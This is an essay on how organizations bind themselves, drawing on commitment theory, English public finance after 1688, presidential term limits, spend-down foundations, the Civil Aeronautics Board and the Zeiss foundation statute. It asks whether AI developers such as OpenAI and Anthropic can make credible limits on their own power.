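# Organizations that limited their own power, and whether AI developers can

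## What it takes for an organization to bind itself

A self-imposed limit is a restriction that an organization accepts on its own power, either freely or to avoid something worse. Governments, charities and companies have all adopted such limits. Some have set a date to close, while others have handed control to a foundation or given up a profitable line of business. Since 2014, several AI developers have similarly promised, in various ways, that profit and competition alone would not decide what they build.

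The limits apply to five things: duration, wealth, control, scope and conduct. The Gates Foundation has limited its duration by planning to close by the end of 2045. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, limited wealth by capping what investors in its for-profit arm could earn, with anything above the cap going to its nonprofit parent. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has limited control by letting trustees with no financial stake elect most of its board. AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, accepted a limit on scope in 1913 when it agreed to give up its telegraph company. OpenAI's "assist clause" limits conduct. The Future of Life Institute's *Company Structure and Mandate* (2026) describes the clause as a promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project and help it instead in the last stages of the race to artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of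 what people can).

### Limits and insulation

A limit on an organization is easily confused with insulation, which protects directors or managers from investors who could otherwise replace them. A rough test is whether more or fewer people can stop the organization afterwards. If a company gives an outside body a veto over its products, one more party can stop it. If a founder keeps ten votes per share while selling most of the company, many investors lose that power, and the company can still do everything it could do before.

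In *The Myth That Insulating Boards Serves Long-Term Value*, Bebchuk (2013) examined the usual defense of insulation, that managers free of impatient shareholders will take the long view, and found it unconvincing for ordinary companies. His essay concerns value to companies and their shareholders, so it does not settle whether insulation can protect a public purpose. But it gives us reason not to assume that people whom nobody can dismiss will use their freedom well.

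Some arrangements both limit a company and insulate it from investors. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), a law paper, uses the term "mission guardians" for people who can override investors to protect a company's stated purpose. Guardians limit the company if they are willing to halt a profitable project, but if they always side with management, they only insulate it. Their formal powers may look the same either way. Since OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, its nonprofit has been able to appoint every director, yet a critic quoted in Fortune (2026) argued that the people in charge are no more constrained than the directors of 2023 were.

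### The commitment problem

A person can gain by giving up a choice. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) illustrates this with a house sale. The house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer announces a ceiling of $16,000, but the seller has no reason to believe it, since the buyer would rather pay $17,000 than lose the house. Now suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person and must forfeit $5,000 if the price goes above $16,000. At a price of $17,000, the house would cost the buyer $22,000 in all, which is more than it is worth to the buyer. A seller who understands the bet will therefore believe the ceiling and accept it.

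Promises work in a similar way. Textbooks list "the right to be sued" among the privileges of a corporation, and Schelling describes it as "the power to make a promise". Few people would lend money to a company, or sign a contract with it, if no court could hold it to its word.

The same essay describes how such devices fail. The seller can offer the third person a modest sum to cancel the bet, so the strength of a commitment depends on how hard it is to reach or persuade the person who can cancel it. If the wording leaves unclear what counts as compliance, the bound party can reinterpret the promise when keeping it becomes difficult, and the other side may even help. Some promises, such as a government's promise to encourage exports "as much as possible", need to be tied to something observable because outsiders cannot see at all whether they are kept. OpenAI's profit cap had a weakness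 of this kind. The Future of Life Institute found that its size was not transparent, and an outsider who does not know the cap cannot tell when a payment exceeds it.

The house buyer wants a better bargain, but an organization that limits itself is more often trying to win trust. It then faces the commitment problem, which is that it is hard to make a promise believable when the promiser will later gain by breaking it. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates this with a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody build there, and announces that it will not pay for dams. People who believed this would build elsewhere. But people can see that once the houses are there, it will be sensible for the government to protect them. So they build, and army engineers put up the dams.

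The government in this story is competent and well-intentioned, and at each date it picks the best action available. In the two-period version of the model, it ignores only how people change their first-period decisions in anticipation of its second-period policy. By the second period, people have already acted, so a policymaker who decides afresh has no reason to consider the policy's effect on those decisions. Economists call this time inconsistency, and it was central to the work for which Kydland and Prescott shared the 2004 Nobel Prize in economics.

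They proposed replacing case-by-case judgment with rules that were simple enough to make a breach obvious and slow to change outside emergencies. They suggested, for example, that new monetary and fiscal rules should take effect only after two years. They also noticed that a powerful group may want such a rule for itself. A majority of workers could rationally choose a constitution that stops it from seizing the wealth of capitalists, because people who do not fear seizure save more, and the extra capital raises wages. The same reasoning applies to a company that wants wary partners to work with it. The company would also face the same danger as the workers, who are most tempted to seize wealth after others have saved it.

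### England after 1688

The best-known historical test concerns kings and their creditors. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) describes a loan of about £100,000 that James I raised in London in 1617, for one year at 10 percent. When the year ended, James paid the interest but did not repay the principal. The lenders then received no interest for several years. The Crown cut the rate to 8 percent in 1624 and repaid the principal only in 1628.

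A ruler can try to earn trust by behaving well. North and Weingast think this seldom lasts, for a reason that may also apply to companies. Reputation restrains a ruler only when future loans are worth more to him than what he could steal today. A king in the middle of an expensive war is most tempted to steal, but he may not survive the war, so he gives little weight to future loans.

The other way is constraint. In the Glorious Revolution of 1688, Parliament's side drove out James II and put William III and Mary II on the throne. From then on, the Crown needed Parliament's assent to change the terms of a loan, and Parliament represented the sort of people who had lent the money. Judges no longer served at the king's pleasure. After 1694, government loans ran through the new Bank of England, which would have had to stop payment if the government stopped paying interest. Two kings had already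 lost their thrones, so the threat of removal was real. William had reason to accept these limits because Parliament in return voted enough tax for a major war against France. North and Weingast call such an arrangement self-enforcing because the main parties still have an incentive to keep it after making it.

Their evidence is how much the government borrowed and at what interest rate. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, while the rate on long-term loans fell from 14 percent in the early 1690s to between 6 and 8 percent by the end of the decade, and to 3 percent in the 1730s. More borrowing at lower rates suggests that lenders came to trust the government more.

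Other historians have disputed that reading. Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt*, found that British rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after the revolution, partly because of wars and instability. The rates moved with Dutch ones and were no lower than those of European states that protected property less. So some of the eventual fall probably had causes outside the English constitution. Stasavage (2002), in *Credible commitment in early modern Europe*, argued that adding people who can veto a default may make a government more credible, depending on the partisan interests in the society.

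In *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, Cox (2012) answers yes but proposes a different mechanism. James II received most of his revenue for life. Parliament granted William the customs duties for six months, then for another six, then for a year. Cox estimates that the discounted value of the revenue Parliament could cut off was 7 percent of the Crown's annual income under James and 69 percent under William and Mary. Tax receipts had drifted down for twenty years, but by 1695 they were more than double their earlier average.

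The dispute doesn't undermine the logic of commitment, but it weakens the hope that outsiders will quickly reward an organization for limiting itself. If Sussman and Yafeh are right, the reward may take decades, which is a problem for any company that adopts a limit to attract money. Cox's account suggests that a limit can be enforced without a lawsuit. An organization that must keep asking others for something it needs, such as taxes, staff or computing power, is easier to hold to its word than one that has already secured a permanent supply.

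### A condition for a limit to hold

These accounts suggest a simple condition. Let G be what the organization would gain by breaking its limit. Let p be the chance that somebody stops or punishes it, L the loss it suffers in that event, and R the support it loses in any case, among employees, customers, donors or allies. The limit holds while

G < pL + R

The term pL covers penalties from courts, regulators and anyone else with the power to impose them. R is close to the value of future dealings, and Schelling pointed out that many agreements survive only because this value outweighs the gain from cheating today. No organization calculates gains and losses as a single mind, as the formula assumes, and people sometimes keep promises at a loss. The formula still helps show what has to change before a limit breaks.

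Suppose the chance of punishment is one half, the loss would be 60, and the lost support is worth 20. Breaking the limit then costs 50. On the day of the promise the gain from breaking it is only 10, so the promise is sincere and cheap. But let the gain grow by 40 percent a year:

| Years since the promise | Gain from breaking it (G) | Cost of breaking it (pL + R) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 50 |
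| 1 | 14.0 | 50 |
| 2 | 19.6 | 50 |
| 3 | 27.4 | 50 |
| 4 | 38.4 | 50 |
| 5 | 53.8 | 50 |

The limit fails in year five, even though nobody's values have changed and nobody lied at the start. Tougher penalties that double the cost to 100 delay the failure only until year seven. If the enforcers lose interest and p falls from one half to one quarter, the cost drops to 35 and the limit fails in year four. If G keeps growing steadily, the limit lasts in this model only if the cost grows at least as fast, for instance because the penalty is a share of the gains instead of a fixed sum.

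### The legal tools

Lawyers have several devices for writing a limit down. They differ a good deal in who holds the release.

A corporate charter is the founding document that a company files with a state to set out its purpose and voting rules. Directors and shareholders can usually amend it together, so a limit in a charter binds only while enough of them want to keep it. (OpenAI's "Charter", which contains the assist clause, is a published statement of principles, not a corporate charter.) The charter can also create share classes with different voting rights. Founders mostly use these to insulate their own control, but a special class can also give outsiders the right to choose directors.

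A public benefit corporation, or PBC, is a for-profit company whose directors must balance investors' interests with a stated public purpose. TIME, writing about Anthropic, says this gives a company "legal room" to follow a mission alongside the duty to make money. The public that is supposed to benefit cannot sue to make directors use that room, because under Delaware law, which governs most large American companies, only shareholders can sue over how directors strike the balance.

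In a trust, trustees hold property or voting rights for a purpose that someone else has set, and they owe their duty to that purpose. How much this restrains a company depends on who appoints the trustees and who can remove them. Anthropic's arrangement includes what *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* calls a "kill switch", which lets a large enough majority of investors fire the trustees.

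A nonprofit has no owners, and it may not hand its surplus to the people who run it. It must use its assets for its stated purpose. In the United States, a state's attorney general, its chief legal officer, can go to court when a charity's directors divert those assets, but can also bargain with them or decide to do nothing. This is the first device so far that gives someone with no stake in the business, and whom the business did not choose, a say in whether it can be released from its commitment. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions before agreeing not to object to OpenAI's plans. The group, which had campaigned against the original proposal, called the result a substantial improvement but still contrary to the charity's mission.

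Of these tools, the consent decree leaves an organization with the least control. It is a settlement between a company and the government that a judge turns into a court order. A company that breaks it can be punished for contempt, and one that wants to change it must ask the court. It is also the least voluntary of these tools, since a company normally signs one to end a lawsuit.

### Reading the record

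Any particular limit raises four questions: what the organization gave up, who could undo the limit, who outside the organization could enforce it, and what happened when keeping it first went against the organization's interests. The last question matters because even an insincere organization would keep a limit that hasn't gone against its interests so far, so keeping one is weak evidence of sincerity.

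The best-known cases of organizations limiting their own power are a poor sample, because an organization that promises restraint and drops it two years later rarely becomes famous for the promise. Constitutions show how large this distortion can be, since scholars have counted the failures as well. A paper that Weingast co-wrote, listed by PolicyEd, cites a finding that the median democracy lasts only sixteen years, and criticizes legal scholars for taking the stability of the American one for granted. Writers on AI pick their precedents in a similar way. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) chose nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering mainly because influential people were already citing them. Spectacular collapses are memorable too, so the cases most likely to be missed are limits that worked without attracting attention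 or lapsed without a fight.

The word "voluntary" needs similar care, because some organizations limit themselves under threat of government action. In *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*, Loke looked for private groups that had restrained a technology with little government involvement. The survey was rough, by Loke's own account, and narrowed 20 leads to six cases worth close study. In several of them, the government looked likely to step in if nobody else did. A large motive for the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on precautions for experiments with recombinant DNA, was to keep outsiders from regulating the field. The physicists who tried in 1939 and 1940 to keep nuclear research from reaching Germany seem to have acted without any such pressure, and Loke counts their effort among the two most successful. AT&T, by contrast, made its 1913 promise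 under threat of an antitrust suit. A limit accepted under threat can still be real, but the threat is part of what deters the organization from breaking it, and a change of government can remove the threat without changing the text of the promise.

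## Term limits and closing dates, 1797 to today

A time limit is the easiest limit on power to write down because it needs only a date. Modern histories of such limits usually start with George Washington, who left the American presidency in 1797 after two terms, although no law required him to.

### The American two-term custom

Washington does not seem to have meant to set a rule. *What Washington Thought of a Third Term*, a later pamphlet, argues that an objection to third terms played no part in the decision to retire. The letters it reprints show a tired man who wanted to go home. In one, Washington allowed for staying on, but only if "imperious circumstances" might make a retreat dishonorable.

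Thomas Jefferson turned Washington's example into a principle. In his January 1805 letter *To John Taylor*, he explained that he had first favored a single term of seven years. He came to think that was too long to be stuck with a bad president, and eight years with an election halfway seemed about right. He worried that voters would keep an old favorite in office into senility, until re-election for life became a habit. If he left after eight years as Washington had, he wrote, "a few more precedents will oppose the obstacle of habit" to anyone who tried to stay longer. He repeated the warning publicly in his 1807 *Letter to the New Jersey Legislature*.

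No court could enforce this custom, so that was left to party delegates and voters, who faced two serious challenges to it before 1940. In 1880, supporters of Ulysses Grant, who had left office three years earlier after two terms, sought the Republican nomination for him again. Grant led on most of the first 35 ballots without reaching a majority, and on the 36th the delegates chose James Garfield. Theodore Roosevelt served most of the murdered William McKinley's term and then won one of his own. On election night in 1904 he cited the custom and promised not to run again. When he sought to return in 1912, he said he had only ruled out a third *consecutive* term. This is the kind of reinterpretation Schelling had in mind when he warned about vague commitments. Roosevelt ran for a new party and came second. Both men had disadvantages besides the custom, since scandals had marked Grant's administration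 and Roosevelt split the Republican vote.

Until 1940, the two-term custom had bound even presidents who wanted more time, as Bernstein writes in *John Adams a Lesson in Losing and Peacefully Leaving*. Franklin Roosevelt broke it that year, when voters gave him a third term by a wide margin soon after Germany conquered France. Washington had made an exception to the custom for roughly such circumstances. A leader who breaks a custom loses only the support of people who care about it, and in 1940 many of those people cared more about the war.

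Roosevelt won again in 1944 and died the next spring. A newly Republican Congress proposed the Twenty-second Amendment in 1947, and the states finished ratifying it in 1951. It bars anyone from being elected president more than twice, but it exempted Harry Truman, who was then in office. The two-term limit had begun as a president's personal choice. Now no president can cancel it alone, because repeal would take two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states.

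### China's limit on the presidency

China's 1982 constitution, written under Deng Xiaoping a few years after Mao Zedong died in power, limited presidents to two consecutive five-year terms. But China's leader governs mainly as head of the Communist Party and of its military commission, and the constitution set no such limit on the party leadership. Still, Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao both gave up the presidency on schedule, in 2003 and 2013, and a handover every ten years began to look normal.

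In February 2018 the party published a long list of constitutional amendments. The one removing the limit was somewhere in the middle. The legislature approved them about two weeks later, with 2,958 of 2,964 delegates voting in favor and two against. Xi Jinping began a third term as president in 2023.

The American and Chinese limits were much alike on paper but differed in who could lift them. An American president would need the agreement of legislators in dozens of states, many of them from the other party, while Xi led the party that controlled the legislature.

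It is a little surprising that Xi's allies bothered with an amendment. Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* that the Chinese government routinely violates the constitution's free speech clause without amending it. They think the term limit was harder to ignore because everyone could see exactly when it ran out.

### How often presidents try to stay

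The same study is the most useful evidence on how term limits fare in general, because it includes attempts that failed. Versteeg and colleagues examined nearly all countries that had a presidential term limit at any point since 2000. They found 234 occasions, in 106 countries, on which an incumbent's last permitted term ran out by August 2018. They then used news reports and scholarship to establish whether each incumbent had tried to stay, how, and with what result. They counted concrete steps as attempts, but not jokes or idle talk among supporters. The count leaves out Xi's removal of the Chinese limit, because his second term still had years to run.

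The study found sixty attempts to evade term limits among 234 incumbents, or 26 percent, although it gives the share as about a third. Without the strongest democracies, the share rises to about half. In 46 of the sixty cases, the leader had first come to power through democratic elections, not a coup.

| Method | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Amending the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Asking courts to reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
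| Governing through a chosen successor | 6 | 2 |
| Writing a new constitution and restarting the count | 5 | 5 |
| Delaying the election | 3 | 3 |
| All methods | 60 | 40 |

Two-thirds of the attempts succeeded, but successful evasions made up only 17 percent of all 234 occasions, so the limit held about five times in six. This figure somewhat overstates how well limits hold, because sixteen of the successful amendments abolished the limit altogether, and a president without a limit never reaches another expiry date to be counted.

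Tajikistan removed its presidential term limit in stages. The 1997 peace accord that ended its civil war limited presidents to a single seven-year term to give the Islamist opposition a real chance at the office. President Emomali Rahmon held a referendum in 2003 that allowed him two more terms, and another in 2016 that removed the limit. His opponents had accepted the limit as part of a bargain, but they could not make him keep it once he had grown stronger.

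All sixteen attempts to abolish a term limit by amendment succeeded, while eleven of the fifteen attempts to add one more term failed. Versteeg and colleagues suspect this is because the strongest presidents seek abolition, while those less sure of their position ask for less.

Special legal barriers to changing term limits did little to stop a dominant president. Rwanda's constitution required a three-quarters vote in both chambers of parliament and a referendum to change the president's term. In 2015 Paul Kagame's supporters met both requirements, winning 98.9 percent of the referendum vote, and he may now stay in office until 2034. In Togo, a high threshold for amendments even blocked an effort to bring term limits back.

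Fifteen of the forty attempts at amendment failed, twelve of them because of popular resistance that the president had not expected. In Paraguay in 2017, President Horacio Cartes had a majority in both chambers and the support of even two opposition parties, whose own former presidents also wanted to run again. The Senate passed the amendment. Protesters then burned part of the Congress building, and the Catholic Church opposed the change. Cartes gave up, announcing his decision in a letter to the archbishop of Asunción.

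Courts were much worse at enforcing term limits. Only Colombia's constitutional court stopped an attempt to evade them, when it blocked Álvaro Uribe from running for a third term in 2010. Judges helped the president in 30 percent of the successful attempts.

A newer count suggests that the practice has continued. *Overstaying Their Welcome* (Grothe and Vaughan, 2026) identifies at least 36 countries whose current head of state has changed the rules or benefited from such a change. The report was written for Freedom House, an American organization that rates countries' political freedom. In 2025 alone, presidents in six countries, including El Salvador, Chad and Cameroon, cleared the way to stay in power longer. Over 85 percent of presidents seeking to prolong their time in office govern countries that Freedom House rates "Not Free". The report does not count the presidents who left on time,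 so its figures cannot show whether presidents who reach a term limit have become more likely to evade it.

Senegal's Constitutional Council is the second court on the short list of those that helped. In 2024 it blocked President Macky Sall's attempt to delay an election, amid strong pressure from civil society. Outsiders can also help. Joseph Kabila left office in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2019, two years late. *Holding the Line*, from the National Democratic Institute, which supports democratic institutions abroad, credits demonstrations, opposition in the senate and diplomatic pressure with persuading him to leave.

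### Why a date is easier to police than a standard

When a constitution sets a date for a president to leave, "anyone who can count" can tell that the time is up, as Versteeg and colleagues put it. If it said instead that presidents must leave before they become too powerful, somebody would have to judge when that was. The people closest to the president would know the most and have the strongest reasons to say that the time had not yet come.

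This makes a breach easier to detect and to resist. Many people will protest only if they expect others to protest too, and under an authoritarian government they may not know how many others agree with them. An attempt to extend a president's term gives them an obvious day to act, which a gradual loss of press freedom does not, and it can unite students, churches and rival parties that agree on little else. In terms of the condition set out earlier, a date raises both the chance that someone stops the breach and the support the president loses by attempting it.

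None of the sixty attempts involved ignoring the constitution outright. Because the limit was clear, presidents turned to formal procedures, which take time and give opponents warning, but forty of the attempts still succeeded.

Leaders can also get around a clear date. In 2008 Vladimir Putin reached Russia's limit of two consecutive terms, became prime minister under a president he could control, and returned to the presidency in 2012. Dixon and Landau (2020), in *Constitutional End Games*, nevertheless see an advantage in limits that allow a later comeback. They argue that a would-be authoritarian is more likely to leave if leaving need not be permanent, and that rivals can gain strength while he is out of office. That seems plausible where rivals are free to organize, but in Russia they were not.

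Even the American amendment has a gap, since it restricts only how often a person may be elected. Versteeg and colleagues cite the law professor Akhil Amar's argument that two politicians could trade the presidency and vice presidency, letting one hold on to power for up to sixteen years. Mulholland, in *Constitutional Loopholes*, links renewed interest in such schemes to President Donald Trump's remarks about a third term and the Trump Organization's "Trump 2028" merchandise.

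A term limit can restrict a leader without restricting the organization. Mexico's presidents served one six-year term each and left, yet the same party governed for over seventy years. The limit may have helped the party. Research that Versteeg and colleagues cite suggests that term limits make authoritarian regimes more stable, because ambitious members can wait their turn instead of plotting a coup. A closing date ends the whole organization, so no successor inherits its power.

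### Foundations that spend themselves out

Julius Rosenwald made a fortune at the retailer Sears, Roebuck and set up the Rosenwald Fund in 1917. The fund is best known for helping to build some 5,000 schools for Black children in the segregated South. In 1928 he required its trustees to spend everything, capital included, within 25 years of his death. He thought that perpetual endowments made trustees timid and tied money to purposes that later generations might not share. Rosenwald died in 1932, and the fund closed in 1948, nine years before the deadline.

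Atlantic Philanthropies followed a similar course on a larger scale. Chuck Feeney, a founder of the airport retailer Duty Free Shoppers, transferred nearly all his wealth to it in the 1980s. Its board later decided to spend the whole endowment during Feeney's lifetime. The foundation gave away about $8 billion in total. It made its last grants in 2016 and closed in 2020, three years before Feeney died.

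The Gates Foundation, the largest example, announced in May 2025 that it would spend $200 billion over the next 20 years and close in 2045. According to PBS's *Bill Gates pledges remaining fortune to Gates Foundation* (2025), it had planned to close later. Gates promised it 99 percent of his remaining fortune, worth about $107 billion at the time, on top of its existing endowment of $77 billion. American tax law generally requires a private foundation to pay out about 5 percent of its assets a year. That would be less than $4 billion a year on the existing endowment, while the new plan implies an average of $10 billion a year.

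A foundation that spends this way makes its promise easier to keep over time, because each grant leaves less money to tempt it to carry on. By contrast, the imaginary company in the previous section had a gain from breaking its promise that grew by 40 percent a year. The foundation's promise is weakest in the early years, and so far the foundation has given up very little to keep it. Gates, who will turn 90 in 2045, has already brought the closing date forward and could presumably also push it back.

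The charity now called the March of Dimes kept going after it had largely achieved its purpose. Franklin Roosevelt, whose legs had been paralyzed since 1921, founded it in 1938 to fight polio. It collected small donations from millions of people and financed the research behind Jonas Salk's vaccine, which proved effective in a large trial in 1954. By 1957 American polio cases had fallen by about 90 percent from their 1952 peak. The charity turned to birth defects in 1958 and later to premature birth, and it still exists.

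The March of Dimes broke no promise by doing this, because it had a goal but no closing date. Its history suggests why a goal is a weak limit. When an organization reaches its goal, its staff, volunteers and donors are still there, and they will usually find another problem worth solving. They may be right to do so. The March of Dimes went on to support newborn screening and better care for premature babies, and it is hard to argue that the country would have been better off without that work.

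### The Civil Aeronautics Board

Government agencies rarely close, and their own leaders even more rarely help close them. The US Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) decided which airlines could fly which routes between states, and at what price. Continental Airlines spent eight years trying to get permission to fly between Denver and San Diego, and finally sued (Navasarkian, 2022, *Economic Regulation of the Commercial Aviation Sector and the 1978 Airline Deregulation*). The board admitted no new major airlines from 1938 to 1976 (Bailey, *Air Transportation Deregulation*).

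The board did not regulate flights within a single state, so its critics could compare those fares with the ones it controlled. In 1974 a California airline charged $18.75 to fly the 338 miles from San Francisco to Los Angeles, while an airline regulated by the board charged $41.67 to fly the 399 miles from Boston to Washington. At hearings held by Senator Edward Kennedy in 1975, investigators examined possible justifications for the higher fares, such as weather and passenger numbers. Part of the gap arose because the intrastate airlines flew fuller planes with more seats, but that was largely a result of price competition.

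Leading economists of the time expected regulators to end up serving the companies they regulated. The CAB had largely done so until new people took charge. In April 1976 its chairman, John Robson, called for much less control over routes and prices, though Aviation Week's *Aviation Daily History* records that he wanted gradual change. Alfred Kahn, an economist who had written the standard work on regulation, took over in 1977, and Bailey, also an economist, joined him on the board. Without waiting for a new law, the board let airlines discount some seats and proposed to open routes to neglected airports, partly to show Congress that competition was safe.

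President Jimmy Carter signed the Airline Deregulation Act in October 1978. The act phased out the Civil Aeronautics Board's control over routes and then over fares, and it set a date for the board to close. The board closed on December 31, 1984, as planned.

The board deserves only part of the credit for giving up its power. Robson had asked for a smaller role, not abolition, and Congress set the closing date. Presidents Ford and Carter had appointed the reformers, several of whom came from universities and could return there, so the board's survival probably mattered less to them than it would have to career officials. Most agencies survive unless somebody abolishes them, but under the 1978 law the CAB would close unless Congress passed a new law to save it.

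### Commercial pressure

One objection to these examples is that keeping to a closing date is easy for an organization with no investors or competitors. This is largely true of the foundations. When Atlantic Philanthropies stopped making grants, no rival took its customers and no shareholder lost money.

The CAB made no profit, but the airlines it protected had a great deal to lose. *Impacts of Airline Deregulation* (Peterson, 2018) reports that most airlines, airports and aircraft manufacturers opposed deregulation, as did the airline unions. In FindLaw's *What Prompted Airline Deregulation 20 Years Ago*, a former acting Transportation Secretary recalls the airline association's forecast that the major carriers would drop 272 nonstop routes and that yearly subsidies would rise from $70 million to more than $1 billion. Some of the harm opponents feared did occur after the law passed. Airlines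 went bankrupt, starting with the large carrier Braniff in 1982, and many employees lost their jobs, but Congress kept the closing date.

Some companies had wanted deregulation, which helped. The board had not allowed Federal Express to use larger planes, so the company had to fly several small ones side by side on busy routes. Congress deregulated air cargo in November 1977, a year before passenger flights. Federal Express shares rose from $9.16 in October to $34.75 in December, so legislators could see that some companies benefited from deregulation.

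So the date survived commercial pressure, but the airlines under that pressure had no power to cancel it. They could lobby Congress, and they lost. In a company that limits its own profits or products, the directors and investors who would gain from lifting the limit often have the votes to do so. Presidents are closer to the position of those directors and investors. They have more to gain personally from staying in office than almost any executive, and those who controlled their legislature and courts could usually arrange to stay.

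### What an ending wastes

The other objection is that a fixed date removes people and institutions just when they have learned their work. Alexander Hamilton made a similar argument against presidential term limits in 1788, and Jefferson preferred eight years to a single term of seven partly to keep good presidents while removing bad ones. A limit can be too tight. Versteeg and colleagues report a general consensus in South Korea that one five-year term is too short to govern effectively. The proposals to change it would not have extended the current president's time in office, which makes it easier to believe that they are meant to improve government.

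At the CAB, the trouble was mostly late planning. Some of its work, such as handling passengers' complaints and reviewing airline mergers, had to continue after it closed. GAO, Congress's auditor, warned in *Civil Aeronautics Board Should Expand Its Sunset Planning* (1980) that transferring these duties would require new legislation. More than four years later, GAO's *Legislation Needed To Clarify Future of Consumer Protection and Federal Preemption* (1984) still left open what would happen to consumer protection. Congress passed the *Civil Aeronautics Board Sunset Act of 1984* that October, less than three months before the board closed.

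The act gave merger decisions to the Transportation Department until the end of 1988, after which they went to the Justice Department. In an early case under the interim arrangement, Trans World Airlines (TWA) wanted to buy Ozark Airlines, which shared its main hub in St. Louis. The Justice Department objected that the merger would reduce competition there (*Justice Dept. Opposes TWA, Ozark Merger*, Los Angeles Times), but the Transportation Department approved it (*TWA Gets Final Approval to Buy Ozark Airlines*, Los Angeles Times, 1986). The CAB, though a more experienced regulator, might well have made the same decision, since it had habitually approved mergers without testing their effect on competition.

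The Gates Foundation has more to lose, with roughly 2,100 employees and more than 11,700 grantees in 2023, according to The NonProfit Times' *Gates Foundation To Sunset, Close in 20 Years*. It has given them 20 years' notice, which is enough time for governments and other donors to take over programs that should outlast it, although Congress used nearly all of the six years it had to hand over the CAB's work.

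## Companies owned by foundations or by their members, 1889 to today

Some founders who want their business to outlive them have given it to an industrial foundation, which owns or controls a company but has no owners itself, so nobody can buy the foundation out. Other businesses are mutuals, which belong to their customers. Both arrangements keep outside investors from taking over, but a mutual can be easier to undo. Its members can sometimes vote to turn it into an ordinary company and keep the proceeds, while a foundation's charter may forbid it to sell its company.

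### Abbe's statute for Zeiss

Ernst Abbe was teaching physics at the University of Jena in the 1860s when Carl Zeiss, a local instrument maker, persuaded him to work out the mathematics of microscope lenses. The results made the firm's microscopes famous, and Abbe became a partner. By the late 1880s he worried that inheritance could destroy the firm. A celebrated optical institute in Munich had gone to ruin when the estate of its manager, Joseph von Fraunhofer, was split up, as Mühlfriedel and Hellmuth explain in *The Company's History of ZEISS* (1996).

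Ernst Abbe first tried to give his shares to the University of Jena, but the law prevented it, according to a chronology by the Carl-Zeiss-Stiftung, the foundation he created instead in 1889. Two years later he transferred to it his own shares and those of Carl Zeiss's son Roderich. The foundation then owned all of Zeiss and part of Schott, the glassworks that supplied Zeiss. By 1904 the foundation was giving the university more money than the state did.

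Abbe went on running the company, so at first he gave up wealth more than control. He wrote the foundation's statute of 1896 to bind his successors. Its 122 paragraphs set out what business the companies could do and how they could use their profits. They also gave employees rights enforceable in court, including a wage that the company could not cut, a yearly supplement that depended on profits, six days' paid leave, severance pay and a pension. No manager could earn more than ten times the average pay of experienced workers. Managers at that limit had to raise workers' pay before they could raise their own, and anyone with the payroll could check whether they had complied.

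Abbe also limited how the statute could be changed. For ten years he could amend it by agreement with the foundation's administrators. After that, according to the text in Abbe's *Gesammelte Abhandlungen III*, the administrators could change it only if new legal, technical or economic conditions made a provision impossible, unworkable or plainly contrary to his intentions. They had to announce every change, with reasons, to the employees, to Abbe's adult descendants to the third generation, to the University of Jena and to two local councils. Any of these could sue within a year to have the change reversed.

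The plaintiffs could not win damages, and any agreement that exempted particular people from a change, or compensated them for it, was void. So managers at Zeiss could not lawfully buy off the workers most likely to sue, whereas Schelling's house seller could buy off the third person in the bet. So that workers would know their rights, everyone over 18 was to get a printed copy of the statute, with new copies handed out in 1921 and every 25 years after that.

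### War, division and the reform of 2004

The statute's weak point was that Abbe had left the foundation's administration to the state government department that dealt with the university. When the Nazis took power in 1933, a loyal party member named Julius Dietz became the foundation's commissioner. The new authorities rewrote the statute and removed a paragraph that required tolerance of employees' origins, religion and political party. Company managers and Abbe's daughter, Grete Unrein, resisted, and the dispute ended in a lawsuit against the interior minister of Thuringia, the state that includes Jena. The old text returned only in November 1945.

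By then Zeiss had also used forced labor, a much worse breach of the statute's spirit. The historian Johannes Bähr, in an excerpt printed with Mühlfriedel and Hellmuth's history, cites an archive list that records 8,081 forced laborers at the Zeiss factory between 1940 and 1945. In October 1944 they made up 29 percent of its workforce. Abbe had given employees the right to go to court, but that right was useless to prisoners in a dictatorship.

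In June 1945 American troops withdrew from Jena and took 122 key employees of Zeiss and Schott west with them. The Soviet authorities then dismantled most of what remained, and in 1948 the East German companies passed into state ownership. The foundation's statute said that if there were no proper administrators, the managers of the optical works would stand in for them. The managers who had gone west relied on this clause, and in 1949 the government there gave the foundation a new legal home in Heidenheim. A foundation called Carl-Zeiss-Stiftung also carried on in Jena, without its factories.

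The two Zeiss companies began suing each other over the name in 1954. A 1971 settlement let the western company use it in the Western bloc and the eastern company use it in the Eastern bloc. After German reunification, the western company took over the core of the eastern one, and the two foundations merged.

The statute itself changed most in 2004. Employee representatives disagreed with the foundation about how far a reform could go, and the dispute reached the Higher Regional Court in Stuttgart, which confirmed that the foundation could adapt the statute under the conditions Abbe had set. Zeiss and Schott became separate corporations with the foundation as their only shareholder, and they stopped guaranteeing each other's debts. A comparison of Abbe's text with the version that the Carl-Zeiss-Stiftung (2024) now uses shows what he managed to fix for good and what he did not:

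| Subject | 1896 statute | Statute today |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 122 paragraphs | 33 paragraphs |
| Top pay | At most ten times the average for experienced workers | In "a reasonable relationship" to duties, performance and the company's position |
| Paid leave | 6 days | At least 15 working days after a year's service |
| Grounds for amendment | Impossible, unworkable or contrary to the founder's intentions | The same |
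| Who can challenge an amendment | Employees, managers, Abbe's descendants, the university, local councils and the foundation's auditors | Employees, managers, Abbe's descendants and the head of the foundation's shareholder council |

Under the current statute, the pay ratio has become a standard that the company's supervisory board has to interpret. More oddly, the last row shows that the university and the councils are no longer among those who can sue, although Abbe wrote that nobody could ever alter the paragraph naming them. Calling a provision "unalterable" evidently restrains later generations only as far as courts and regulators are willing to enforce it.

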